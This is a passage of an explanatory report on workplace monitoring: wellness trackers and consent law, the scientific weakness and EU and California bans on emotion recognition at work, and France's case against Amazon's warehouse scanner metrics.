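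Presenting the charge as a discount would not change much. If an employer raised everyone's premium by $300 and gave $300 back to workers who wear a tracker, those who refuse would pay the same amount as under a $300 penalty.

Supporters of incentives argue that people who look after their health save the insurer money and should get some of it back. That would be fairer if the programmes saved money, but the Illinois trial found no savings. If a programme saves nothing, rewards paid for by higher premiums move money from people who refuse to people who take part. In Illinois, non-participants were more likely to be in the lowest quarter of earners and had higher medical costs. Jones and colleagues say these findings support the concern that incentives tied to insurance could raise premiums for unhealthy, low-income workers.

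### Consent in European and American law

European law treats an employee's consent as unreliable by default. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. These requirements are close to those of FRIES, except that consent need not be enthusiastic. The regulation's preamble also warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power.

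In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that employees can almost never freely give or refuse consent to their employer. They discussed a company that gives its staff fitness trackers as presents, and thought that only the employee should have access to the health data. They objected even to an outside firm collecting the data and giving the employer a summary of the whole workforce. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but it makes a European employer's access to wellness data legally risky, even if every employee has signed a consent form.

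Consent at work is still possible when refusal has no consequences. The authorities' 2020 guidelines give the example of a film crew working in part of an office, where employees who don't want to be filmed can sit at equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. A wellness tracker could meet this standard only if people who declined it lost nothing, including their manager's good opinion. Otherwise the employer needs another legal ground, such as a duty to protect workers' safety, and must meet extra conditions because health data are especially sensitive.

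American disability law focuses more on medical tests than on data collection in general. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer require an employee to have a medical examination only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Examinations in voluntary health programmes are exempt from this requirement. The employer must keep all examination results confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

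The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, applied these rules to wearables in a December 2024 fact sheet. It said that using a wearable to collect information about someone's physical or mental condition may count as a medical examination. It also warned that an employer could break discrimination law by acting on what the data suggest, for example by dismissing a woman because her heart rate and temperature indicate that she is pregnant. A fact sheet has no legal force of its own, so if the commission withdrew it, employers would still have the same duties under the act.

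US law has been much less clear about when a programme with financial rewards is still voluntary. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 raised the general limit on health-related incentives from 20% to 30% of the cost of insurance, and to 50% for programmes to stop smoking. Because the average family policy cost $18,764 in 2017, Jones and colleagues calculate that many employers could set rewards or penalties of more than $5,000. In 2016 the EEOC adopted its own 30% limit, based on the cost of covering the employee alone. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued, and a federal court ruled in 2017 that the EEOC had not adequately explained why an incentive of that size left participation voluntary. The limit lapsed at the start of 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial rewards, such as a water bottle, for many programmes, but it withdrew the proposal within weeks.

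Workers may also overestimate their privacy protection. A participant in the study by Chowdhary and colleagues said that people know of HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, and wrongly assume that it covers their employer. HIPAA generally applies to health providers and insurers, so it may cover data from a tracker offered through the company's health plan, but it usually does not cover data that the employer collects directly.

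### The case for voluntary programmes

A free watch can be worth having even if it doesn't lower the wearer's blood pressure. Many people buy trackers themselves because they like to know how they sleep or how far they walk, so an employer that provides one is giving them something they value. Employees in Illinois could also attend classes and health checks during paid working hours, which was a benefit even though the average effect on health was not measurable.

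Some workers may benefit much more than the average. One person interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues had taken on so many projects to prove themselves that they kept working while ill with typhoid, and believed an app might have warned them earlier. *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value* (Miller, 2021) cites other research in which help with managing chronic conditions led to lasting improvements in health. A programme for people with diabetes who ask for help could therefore succeed where a company-wide step-counting contest fails.

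Dyrbye and colleagues defend smartwatches as something hospitals can offer now while they work on the causes of stress, which take longer to fix. In a 2022 survey they cite, 63% of US physicians had symptoms of burnout. Even a small chance of helping some of them may justify the price of a watch, as long as the hospital does not treat it as a substitute for hiring more staff.

None of these benefits requires the employer to see the data. One participant in the consent study suggested giving each worker $500 to spend on a health device or gym membership, without asking how they used it. The employer would lose the group statistics, and some workers might buy a watch and never wear it, but nobody would have to explain a refusal.

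## Reading workers' emotions from face and voice, and the laws against it

Emotion recognition means inferring someone's emotional state from their face, voice, body signals or behaviour. At work, it is best known from jobs where showing the right emotion is part of the service, such as answering phones. A frown can be as misleading a sign of emotion as a fast pulse. The European Union and California have both banned most emotion recognition at work. The EU's ban has applied since February 2025, and California's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

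### From a frown to a label

A facial system finds the face in a video frame and marks points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows. It estimates which facial muscles are active from how these points move. Many systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It gives each visible movement a number, such as 4 for a lowered brow and 12 for raised lip corners. Other systems skip this step and learn directly from the image.

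A classifier then gives each emotion on its list a score z, and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose Rosa, a call-centre worker, frowns at a confusing form. The software scores her 2 for anger, 1 for neutral and 0 for happiness, which gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so a face that fits none of the labels still gets one. If "concentrating" isn't on the list, the software will probably label Rosa's frown as anger.

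Voice systems measure pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and interruptions. Anger and delight can both make people speak loudly, quickly and at a higher pitch, so these measurements are better at showing how strong an emotion is than whether it is pleasant. The speaker's words can help distinguish anger from delight. Speech recognition transcribes the call, and a keyword list or language model rates the text, though "thanks a lot" can be sincere or sarcastic.

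The labels used to train emotion-recognition models usually come from actors told to look or sound angry, or from people who choose a label for each clip. Because nobody recorded what the person in the clip felt, a model trained on these labels learns only how an expression seems to observers.

### Coaching by tone of voice

Alex Pentland, whose laboratory developed the sociometric badge, co-founded the voice-analysis company Cogito, which the software company Verint bought in 2024. Kevin Roose's New York Times article *A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss* (2019) describes how the insurer MetLife used Cogito's software. It listened to calls and put icons on the worker's screen. A speedometer meant that she was talking too fast, a coffee cup that she sounded sleepy, and a heart that she should show more empathy.

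Software can measure pace directly, but the prompt about sleepiness relies on a guess about the worker's body, and the one about empathy relies on a judgement about how she relates to the caller.

Roose reported that supervisors could see a tally of the prompts, and that the software alerted them if a worker minimised its window. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions writes that supervisors at MetLife and another insurer, Humana, received a report showing which workers had been given the most suggestions. The federation sponsored California's ban and has an interest in the matter, but its account agrees with Roose's on this point.

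Counting the prompts each worker receives turns coaching into a ranking, which may depend on who gets which calls. A worker who handles life insurance claims may speak slowly and quietly to a caller whose husband has just died. The software could show her a coffee cup icon on every call, making her look worse than a colleague who sells policies.

### Burger King's Patty

In February 2026 Burger King announced Patty, an assistant in restaurant workers' headsets. Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI powered headsets* (2026) describes it mainly as a practical aid. Workers can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and it alerts the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke. It can also detect words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share the results with managers. According to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*, managers can ask how friendly their restaurant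 is.

Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty was for coaching and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". CX Today's *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru* adds that the company combines the results by team and does not intend the system to record conversations. But Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* reports that Patty listens to every drive-through conversation and scores workers on friendliness. Both accounts could be partly right, since software has to process each worker's speech before it can produce a team total. Even a team total reveals an individual's result when only one person is taking orders, as can happen on a night shift.

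Counting courteous words measures whether workers follow a script. It is not emotion recognition in the ordinary sense, even if the result is called "friendliness", because a worker can say "please" while furious or forget to while cheerful. The count may not be a good measure of friendliness either. A worker who patiently helps a confused customer could score lower than one who recites the greeting and rushes the order.

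The distinction would be much harder to draw if Patty analysed how people say the words, because marking a "thank you" as insincere would mean inferring the speaker's state of mind. Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, has said the company is "iterating" on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut.

### What expressions reveal about feelings

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found weak evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, that the face occurs only with that emotion, or that these patterns hold across cultures and situations. In the studies they reviewed, adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and people also scowl when concentrating or hearing a bad joke.

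Such figures make a scowl hard to interpret. If Rosa is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments in a working week and scowls in 30% of those 50, she scowls in anger 15 times. If she also scowls in 4% of the other 950 moments, that adds 38 scowls. A camera that detected every scowl and labelled it "anger" would be right 15 times out of 53, or 28% of the time, and would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments. The 5% rate of anger and the 4% rate of other scowls are invented, but a better camera could not fix these errors, because they come from the link between faces and feelings.

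A later meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), similarly found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time, and a full or partial expression about 23% of the time. The average correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. So faces carry some information about emotion, but far too little to identify how one person feels at a given moment.

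The best evidence on the other side is *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. They used machine learning to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sports, across world regions. This seriously challenges the view that expressions are mostly arbitrary. However, the researchers linked expressions to situations and did not ask the people in the videos how they felt. Even if an average across millions of videos is sound, a reading of one face may not be.

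In *“I Didn't Know I Looked Angry”* (2022), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied 15 office workers at a technology company for one day. Software estimated the workers' emotions from their faces while they recorded their own feelings in a diary. Accounting for what people were doing at work raised agreement between the software and the diaries to at most 58.6%. The study was too small and short to establish an error rate for office workers in general, but its result fits the earlier findings on stress, where a wearable's score often disagreed with the wearer's own report.

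### Racial bias and newer models

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue tested two commercial systems on photographs of 400 professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap closed as their smiles widened. Because nobody knew how the players felt, Rhue could show that the systems treated similar expressions differently by race but could not measure the systems' accuracy.

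The study's results for these products are now out of date. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the emotion feature from its face-analysis service, partly because experts did not agree on what "emotions" are. The study's method is still a good model for testing current products. An employer could compare a product's scores for matched expressions before using it on staff.

More recent models are much better at naming posed expressions. In *Evaluating the Performance of General Purpose Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* (2025), Benjamin Nelson and colleagues tested three general-purpose models on a standard set of photographs of actors. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Experimental, matched or exceeded human performance, though the models often misclassified fear. Newer models have since replaced both and may well do better. But the right answer in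 such a test is the emotion an actor was told to display, so a model could score 100% and still be wrong about what Rosa feels when she frowns at a form.

Emotions are harder to recognize in natural speech. Tiantian Feng, Thanathai Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) entered a competition to sort podcast clips into emotion categories such as anger, contempt and sadness. One of their systems had an average F1 score just above 0.4, which beat more than 95% of the entries. That is well above guessing, but a manager could not safely rely on it to judge a single call. The score also only measures how well the system matched the emotions that listeners heard in the voice.

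Models will probably continue to get closer to matching human observers' judgments of emotion. But an observer's impression can differ from what the worker feels, and more training on observers' labels does not solve that problem.

### The labour of showing the right emotion

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings and how one shows them as part of a paid job. For example, a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger because the airline expects it. Emotion recognition allows an employer to check all day whether workers are smiling.

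Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023). Participants regarded the technology as a deep invasion of privacy. The interviews also suggested that it could increase emotional labour, since workers might have to perform the emotions their employer wanted, or might put on a neutral or cheerful face to keep the software from detecting how they felt. Hiding feelings this way would also make a well-being tool's data unreliable, because the tool would record the faked expressions.

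In a related survey, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Shanley Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues asked 395 people about the possible benefits and harms of emotion AI at work. About a third saw no benefit to themselves. About half raised privacy concerns, and roughly a third mentioned that an employer might believe wrong inferences or base unfair decisions on them. Some thought the monitoring would harm the well-being it was supposed to protect. The researchers recruited extra people of colour, transgender people and people with mental illness, because mistakes might harm them more.

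Neither study measured what happened to workers after an employer installed a system. The studies show what people fear and why, and the fears are reasonable given the evidence on accuracy. Call-centre workers whose supervisors listen to their calls already have to sound pleasant, so it would take a trial to find out how much emotional labour the technology adds.

### The case for using it

Vendors argue that a supervisor can listen to only a few calls, usually long afterwards, whereas software can comment on every call in time to improve it. MetLife told Roose that customer satisfaction had risen by 13% with Cogito, but Roose gave no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. HR Dive reports that executives at the consultancy Korn Ferry see uses for emotion recognition in hiring, training and safety monitoring, and cite a forecast that the market could reach $9 billion by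 2030.

Employers also want to keep some uses that could protect staff. A coalition quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed software that detects shouting or calls for help, in-vehicle tools that spot unsafe driving, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replied that other methods could do all of this just as well. This seems right for many of these uses, because software can detect a shout from its volume or dangerous driving from sharp braking without inferring anyone's emotions.

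Voice coaching is easier to defend because it can work even if the emotion labels are wrong. If callers are happier when workers slow down, a prompt to slow down is useful whether or not the worker was anxious. A vendor could test this by giving the prompts to a random half of the staff and comparing customer ratings. But this also weakens the case for emotion recognition, because the prompt requires only a measurement of pace.

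### Europe's ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to both the vendor and the employer, even if the worker consents. The act's preamble cites the scientific objections as a reason for the ban, including the limited reliability of such systems and the way expressions vary between cultures and situations. These objections are close to the criteria Barrett and her colleagues used.

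The article does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that use it, as does the act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". Biometric data here means data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It includes data from the face, voice, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of a written message. Under the guidelines, the ban therefore covers inferring sadness from a worker's voice but not from the text of her e-mails, though data protection law still applies to the e-mails.

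The preamble allows software to detect a smile, a frown or a raised voice, as long as it does not use them to infer emotions. It also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the rule.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft. Medical uses include helping an autistic employee interpret other people's expressions. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify, and neither does a system meant to detect burnout or depression.

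The Commission's examples include call centres, which may use voice analysis to detect angry customers but not to track their employees' emotions. However, a system used only for personal training is acceptable if the results do not go to the human resources department and cannot affect appraisal, promotion or the working relationship. The tally that supervisors reportedly received at MetLife would not meet these conditions.

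Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. National authorities have had the power to impose these fines since August 2025, but there is no widely reported fine under Article 5(1)(f). Regulators can also use data protection law, as Hungary's data protection authority did in 2022 when it fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software to analyse emotions in recorded customer-service calls.

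The guidelines do not bind courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether they are right about the biometric requirement, the training exception or the treatment of stress.

### California's ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, one of four workplace AI laws he signed that day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data.

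Under California's law, a "workplace surveillance tool" can be almost any system that collects data on employees other than by a person watching them. The definition covers communications as well as biometrics, so software that infers sadness from the text of an employee's e-mails could break the law even though the EU's ban doesn't cover it. The law applies only if the tool also uses artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. It therefore doesn't stop a supervisor from listening to a call and writing down that an employee sounds angry.

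| | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | Inferring emotions with AI | Inferring emotional state, or collecting neural data, with AI |
| Data covered | Biometric data, according to the Commission | Any data a surveillance tool collects |
| People covered | Workers and, according to the Commission, job applicants | Employees, in public and private organisations |
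| Exceptions | Medical or safety reasons | A disputed safety provision, and some aviation, space and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |

California's law has no medical exception. It does exempt developing aircraft for national airspace and products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. The exemption covers only operations where a federal law, regulation or binding contract applies and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with it, so an aerospace company could not rely on it to analyse the mood of its canteen staff.

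The safety provision is the least clear part of the law. It still allows the use of a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Anthony Chen, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, calls the exception broad. If he is right, an employer may infer emotions as long as the purpose is safety. But the final condition may also apply to safety tools, in which case the provision only confirms that ordinary cameras and alarms are still legal.

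The bill's history gives some support to each reading. California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), which analyzes the May version, shows that the bill then allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions or use neural data. Legislators later dropped that explicit condition, which suggests that they meant to allow more. But the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) suggest the opposite. The official summary listed safety among the bill's exemptions in July, and legislators deleted it from that list in August. No court has ruled on the question, because the law is not yet in force.

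### What legislators removed, and who can collect the $500

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan introduced a much wider bill. LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026) records six rounds of amendments between March and August. The biggest cuts came in the summer, and the California Senate's *AB 65 (Aguiar-Curry)*, a set of committee analyses named after an unrelated bill, lists five bans that Bryan agreed to drop. Employers would have been forbidden to:

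- use surveillance tools to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, or to prevent compliance with them
- infer whether workers were engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union
- draw inferences from a worker's gait
- use facial recognition to draw inferences for dismissal or discipline
- infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability

Other laws still prohibit many of the underlying acts. For example, an employer may not dismiss someone for their religion, however it learned of that religion. The loss of the gait ban matters more, because software may now analyse how a warehouse worker walks as long as it does not infer an emotional state. Employers had asked to keep gait analysis for planning warehouse layouts and job duties.

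The same amendments limited the ban to tools that use AI. The final law protects "employees". Earlier versions expressly included independent contractors, whom employers had wanted to exclude.

Legislators also weakened enforcement. Earlier versions gave workers a private right of action, meaning they could sue their employer themselves. California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* reports that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed this right, but California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) describes the bill as still containing it after the Senate vote. The final text matches the hospital association's account. It provides for enforcement by public prosecutors and the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, and contains no clause allowing employees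 to sue.

However, a later clause lists "an employee" among those who may recover the penalty, either as a statutory penalty paid to the employee or as a civil penalty, but not both. Most likely, this means that the commissioner or a prosecutor brings the case and the employee may receive the money. A worker's lawyer could argue that the mention of an employee would be pointless unless the employee can claim the penalty directly. California's Private Attorneys General Act may offer another route, because it lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties under the Labor Code, which includes AB 1883. The courts have not settled either argument.

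Under an August amendment, the commissioner "may" enforce the law but no longer has to. This could matter in practice because, according to the California Assembly analysis, the commissioner works mainly on wages and hours, and enforcing the wider May version could cost millions of dollars.

The total an employer owes under the $500 penalty depends on how officials count violations. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026), a law firm's note, says they might count per employee, per use or per incident. For a call centre with 200 workers who each handle 40 calls a day, one violation per worker would cost at most $100,000, which a large insurer could treat as a business expense. One violation per call would cost up to $4 million for a single day. Courts can also order an employer to stop, and enforcers can seek punitive damages and legal fees.

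### A wristband that scores stress

Suppose Ana's hospital gives nurses a wristband and shows their stress scores to a manager. Pulse is a physiological characteristic, so the wristband probably meets the biometric requirement in EU law. It is less clear whether stress counts as an emotion. The act's preamble gives happiness, anger and shame as examples and excludes pain and fatigue, but does not mention stress. However, the Commission has said that general stress monitoring cannot use the safety exception, which suggests that it considers such monitoring covered by the ban. Showing the scores to a manager would therefore be legally very risky in the EU.

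California's law does not define "emotional state", so a vendor could argue that its score measures only bodily strain, not felt stress. That claim would fit the evidence on commercial scores, but it would be hard to reconcile with marketing the score as a guide to how employees are coping. The vendor could not make this argument if its software told a manager "Ana is anxious", because the software would have inferred an emotional state, whether or not the inference was correct.

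The AI requirement could matter here too. A fixed formula that turns heartbeat timings into a number may not count as a system that infers how to produce its output, but a model trained on questionnaires almost certainly does. An employer may not know which kind it has bought, because some vendors keep the calculation secret.

Some wristbands also measure skin conductance. California defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from "nonneural" information. The sympathetic nerves that control sweating belong to the peripheral nervous system, so one could argue that a skin conductance sensor measures their activity.

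The opposite view, that skin conductance is not neural data, is stronger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223 (Becker)* (2024) analysed a consumer privacy bill that defines neural data the same way as AB 1883. It treated the physical effects of nerve activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate, as nonneural. Sweating is also a physical effect, controlled by the same branch of the nervous system that widens the pupils. However, the committee counted some indirect measurements as neural, including brain scans that track blood flow. Its examples did not include skin conductance, and its view of a different bill would not bind a court interpreting AB 1883.

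Commentators already disagree about what the definition covers. Chen reads it as excluding inferences from heart rate. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of ‘emotional AI’ at work* describes it as including facial expressions and voice characteristics, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of nonneural information. The disagreement doesn't affect most emotion recognition, because inferring an emotional state is illegal whatever the source. It matters for an employer that collects skin conductance data but doesn't infer emotions from it.

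If a hospital gives Ana a wristband whose readings only she can see, it can argue that it is not using a surveillance tool on an employee, which is what California bans. Europe's ban applies regardless of who sees the result, so the wristband could still fall under it if it infers emotions. No authority has clearly said how these bans apply to wellness gifts.

### A voice coach and a fatigue camera

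Whether a voice coach complies with both laws can depend on its prompts. "You are speaking at 190 words a minute" only describes speech, but "You sound irritated" requires inferring an emotion and would probably break both laws unless an exception applies. In Europe, the employer might use the Commission's exception for private training, but California has no such exception.

The heart icon is harder to classify. A vendor could say that it describes how the worker's voice sounds to a customer, not how she feels. A regulator could reply that saying she lacks empathy is a judgement about her emotional state. The vendor's position is plausible for a prompt about a specific behaviour, such as interrupting, but weaker for a score that managers read as a measure of how much she cares.

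Patty's word count does not seem to infer an emotional state under California's law, and under the Commission's guidelines, tone of voice is biometric data but the content of speech is not. If Burger King also analyzes tone of voice to judge whether workers are cheerful, both bans are likely to apply.

Europe's guidelines allow a call centre to detect a customer's anger, but California's law is less clear. It bans using a tool "on employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and a tool that records both sides of a call is arguably used on employees even if it infers only the customer's emotions. A court would probably allow customer-only analysis because the law's title and purpose concern the surveillance of workers, but the text contains no explicit exception for it.

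A camera that detects drooping eyelids in a lorry cab carries the least legal risk of these tools under either law. The preamble to the European law classes fatigue as a physical state, and it lists monitoring drivers and pilots to prevent accidents as an example of what isn't emotion recognition. California's law has no similar statement, but sleepiness isn't ordinarily called an emotion, and eyelid movement seems to count as nonneural for the same reason as pupil dilation.

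The answer changes if the same camera also reports that a driver is angry. In Europe, the employer would have to show that it detects anger to protect life or health and does not use the results to evaluate the driver. In California, the answer would depend on the disputed safety provision. The California Assembly analysis gave a security camera that detects "unease" as an example of a tool that could face enforcement, though that analysis covered the May version.

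The clearest test of the safety provision is a headband that measures brain waves to detect fatigue. Such a headband collects neural data by any definition, so if it uses AI, an employer in California can require it only if the provision permits otherwise banned practices for safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes one such product, SmartCap, which its maker markets for mine safety. The company also offers customers reports and monitoring through a management application, so an employer relying on the safety provision would have to explain why it needed to keep the readings after the alarm had woken the driver.

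## Warehouse scanners and the French case against Amazon

A warehouse scanner measures work more directly than a wristband or a camera. Workers scan barcodes so that the company knows where each item is, and each scan also records who handled the item and when, to the second. The gaps between scans are much harder to interpret. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, largely for how it monitored these gaps and how long it kept the data. Two years later the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, found the monitoring lawful but the storage excessive, and cut the fine to €15 million.

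### From a scan to a warning letter

CNIL inspectors visited two Amazon warehouses in November 2019. According to *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the resulting decision, they found that Amazon divided the work into direct and indirect tasks. Workers did direct tasks, such as storing, picking and packing items, with a scanner that also gave them instructions. Indirect tasks, such as moving bins or training a new colleague, left a much less complete record.

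Software can use the scans to calculate how many items a worker scans per hour and how long the gap is between one scan and the next. Amazon also tracked 43 indicators of quality. The legal dispute centred on three indicators based on the length of a gap.

| Indicator | What triggered it | What Amazon used it to find |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Less than 1.25 seconds between two items during storage | Careless or unsafe storage |
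| Idle time | No scan for ten minutes or more | Technical faults, workers who needed help, unauthorised breaks |
| Latency under ten minutes | No scan for one to ten minutes | Late starts and early finishes around shifts and breaks |

Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. Idle time appeared on their screens as a blue bar. They could look up data from the past 31 days, either raw or as hourly, daily and weekly statistics.

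Amazon sent workers an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining if they had too much idle time, or if their performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next. The CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions had followed such letters, so gaps between scans could affect a worker's job.

### One shift in the data

Inès is an invented worker who stores items from 6:00 to 13:30, with a half-hour break at 9:30. When nothing interrupts her, she stores one item every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. The table applies Amazon's 2019 thresholds to her shift.

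| Time | What happens | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00–6:04 | She walks to her station | Four minutes of latency |
| 7:20 | She scans two identical phone cases a second apart | A Stow Machine Gun error |
| 8:10–8:18 | She goes to the toilet | No scans for eight minutes, and 24 fewer items |
| 9:27–9:30 | She stops early for her break | Three minutes of latency |
| 10:00–10:02 | She walks back | Two minutes of latency |
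| 11:15–11:29 | A pallet blocks her aisle | 14 minutes of idle time, and 42 fewer items |

Inès loses 31 minutes in all and stores 1,167 items instead of 1,260. If the software divides that total by her seven hours of working time, her rate falls 7%, from 180 to about 167 items an hour.

The CNIL described the latency indicator as covering any interruption of one to ten minutes during a direct task, so Inès's toilet break would trigger a flag. The Conseil d'État later found that the indicator covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks, in which case the toilet break lowers her rate but triggers no flag. If the toilet were further away and the trip took 11 minutes, she would get an idle-time flag on either account.

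The blocked aisle produces the same blue bar as a 14-minute chat with a friend. A supervisor who walks over at 11:25 will see the pallet blocking the aisle. Three weeks later, the supervisor and the worker may both have forgotten it, but the bar will still be in the system. How long an employer keeps the data therefore affects fairness as well as privacy.

Repeated delays can also lead to a warning letter. Ten per cent of seven hours is 42 minutes, so three such blockages a day would bring Inès to the threshold for a letter if she had lost no time the week before.

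### Why the CNIL imposed the fine

The CNIL began investigating after press reports about Amazon's warehouses, and also received complaints from employees. Its summary, *Employee monitoring* (2024), says the system affected several thousand people. Wolters Kluwer, citing the decision, reports that the two inspected warehouses had 2,714 employees and over 3,000 temporary workers, and that Amazon's warehouses across France had 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019.

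An employer can process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the workers' own interests and rights do not outweigh that need. The CNIL accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in the quality and safety of its operations. But it ruled that the three gap indicators were too intrusive, because Amazon already had many other real-time measures for the same purposes. Workers can expect some supervision, but in the CNIL's view they could not reasonably expect their employer to track their actions to the second. The idle-time and latency indicators also meant that a worker might have to justify even the shortest pause.

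The other main ground was data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The CNIL considered what each management task required, and none required every detail of the past month. A supervisor needs live data and perhaps some weekly totals to help a struggling worker or move somebody to a busier team. Weekly statistics for each worker are enough to plan shifts, appraise staff or decide who needs training, since a mistake that a worker keeps making because of poor training will show up in them.

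At 1,167 items a shift, Inès would handle more than 25,000 items over about 22 shifts in 31 days, and Amazon would hold the time at which she handled each one. Under the CNIL's alternative, Amazon would keep only four or five weekly summaries.

The CNIL also found that Amazon had not properly informed temporary workers about the data collection until April 2020. Amazon had not told employees or visitors enough about its video cameras, and several people viewed the footage through one shared account with a weak password.

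In setting the fine, the CNIL considered the number of workers, the continuous pressure that such detailed monitoring put on them and the competitive advantage Amazon gained from it. The decision limited what Amazon could record and keep about Inès, but the CNIL did not challenge the company's high performance targets, which it thought could justify a scanner system.

### Amazon's defence

Amazon called the CNIL's conclusions factually incorrect and said that such systems were standard in the industry. It defended the fast-scan indicator on grounds of quality and safety, arguing that workers who store items too quickly may not have inspected them, or may be twisting and reaching in ways that cause injury. It said that idle time revealed failures in the supply chain, including some that could be dangerous. It also said that live data helped it plan, for example by moving people from storing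 to packing during a rush of orders so that no team was overloaded.

The safety argument is fairly strong for the fast-scan indicator, which flags people for going too fast and so cannot by itself push anyone to speed up. The argument is weaker for idle time. To find a blocked aisle, a manager needs to know where scans have stopped, but has no obvious need for a month-old record of who was standing there.

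Amazon offered to drop the fast-scan indicator, raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and keep data for seven days instead of 31. Under the new threshold, Inès would have had no idle-time flags. The offer suggests that Amazon could run its warehouses without such close monitoring, although a company facing a fine may give up something it finds useful. The CNIL still fined Amazon, because none of these changes was in force when the inspectors visited.

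### What the appeal changed

On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État ruled that all three indicators met the legitimate-interest test, according to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts. The court found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon needed and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

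PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the court's reasons. The fast-scan indicator applied to only one of the four direct tasks and was meant to find mistakes, not to impose a speed. Idle time counted only after more than ten consecutive minutes and did not affect legally required breaks. The latency indicator covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The court therefore saw a few narrow checks rather than the constant monitoring of every pause that the CNIL had seen. A company that flagged every two-minute gap throughout the day could not safely rely on this ruling.

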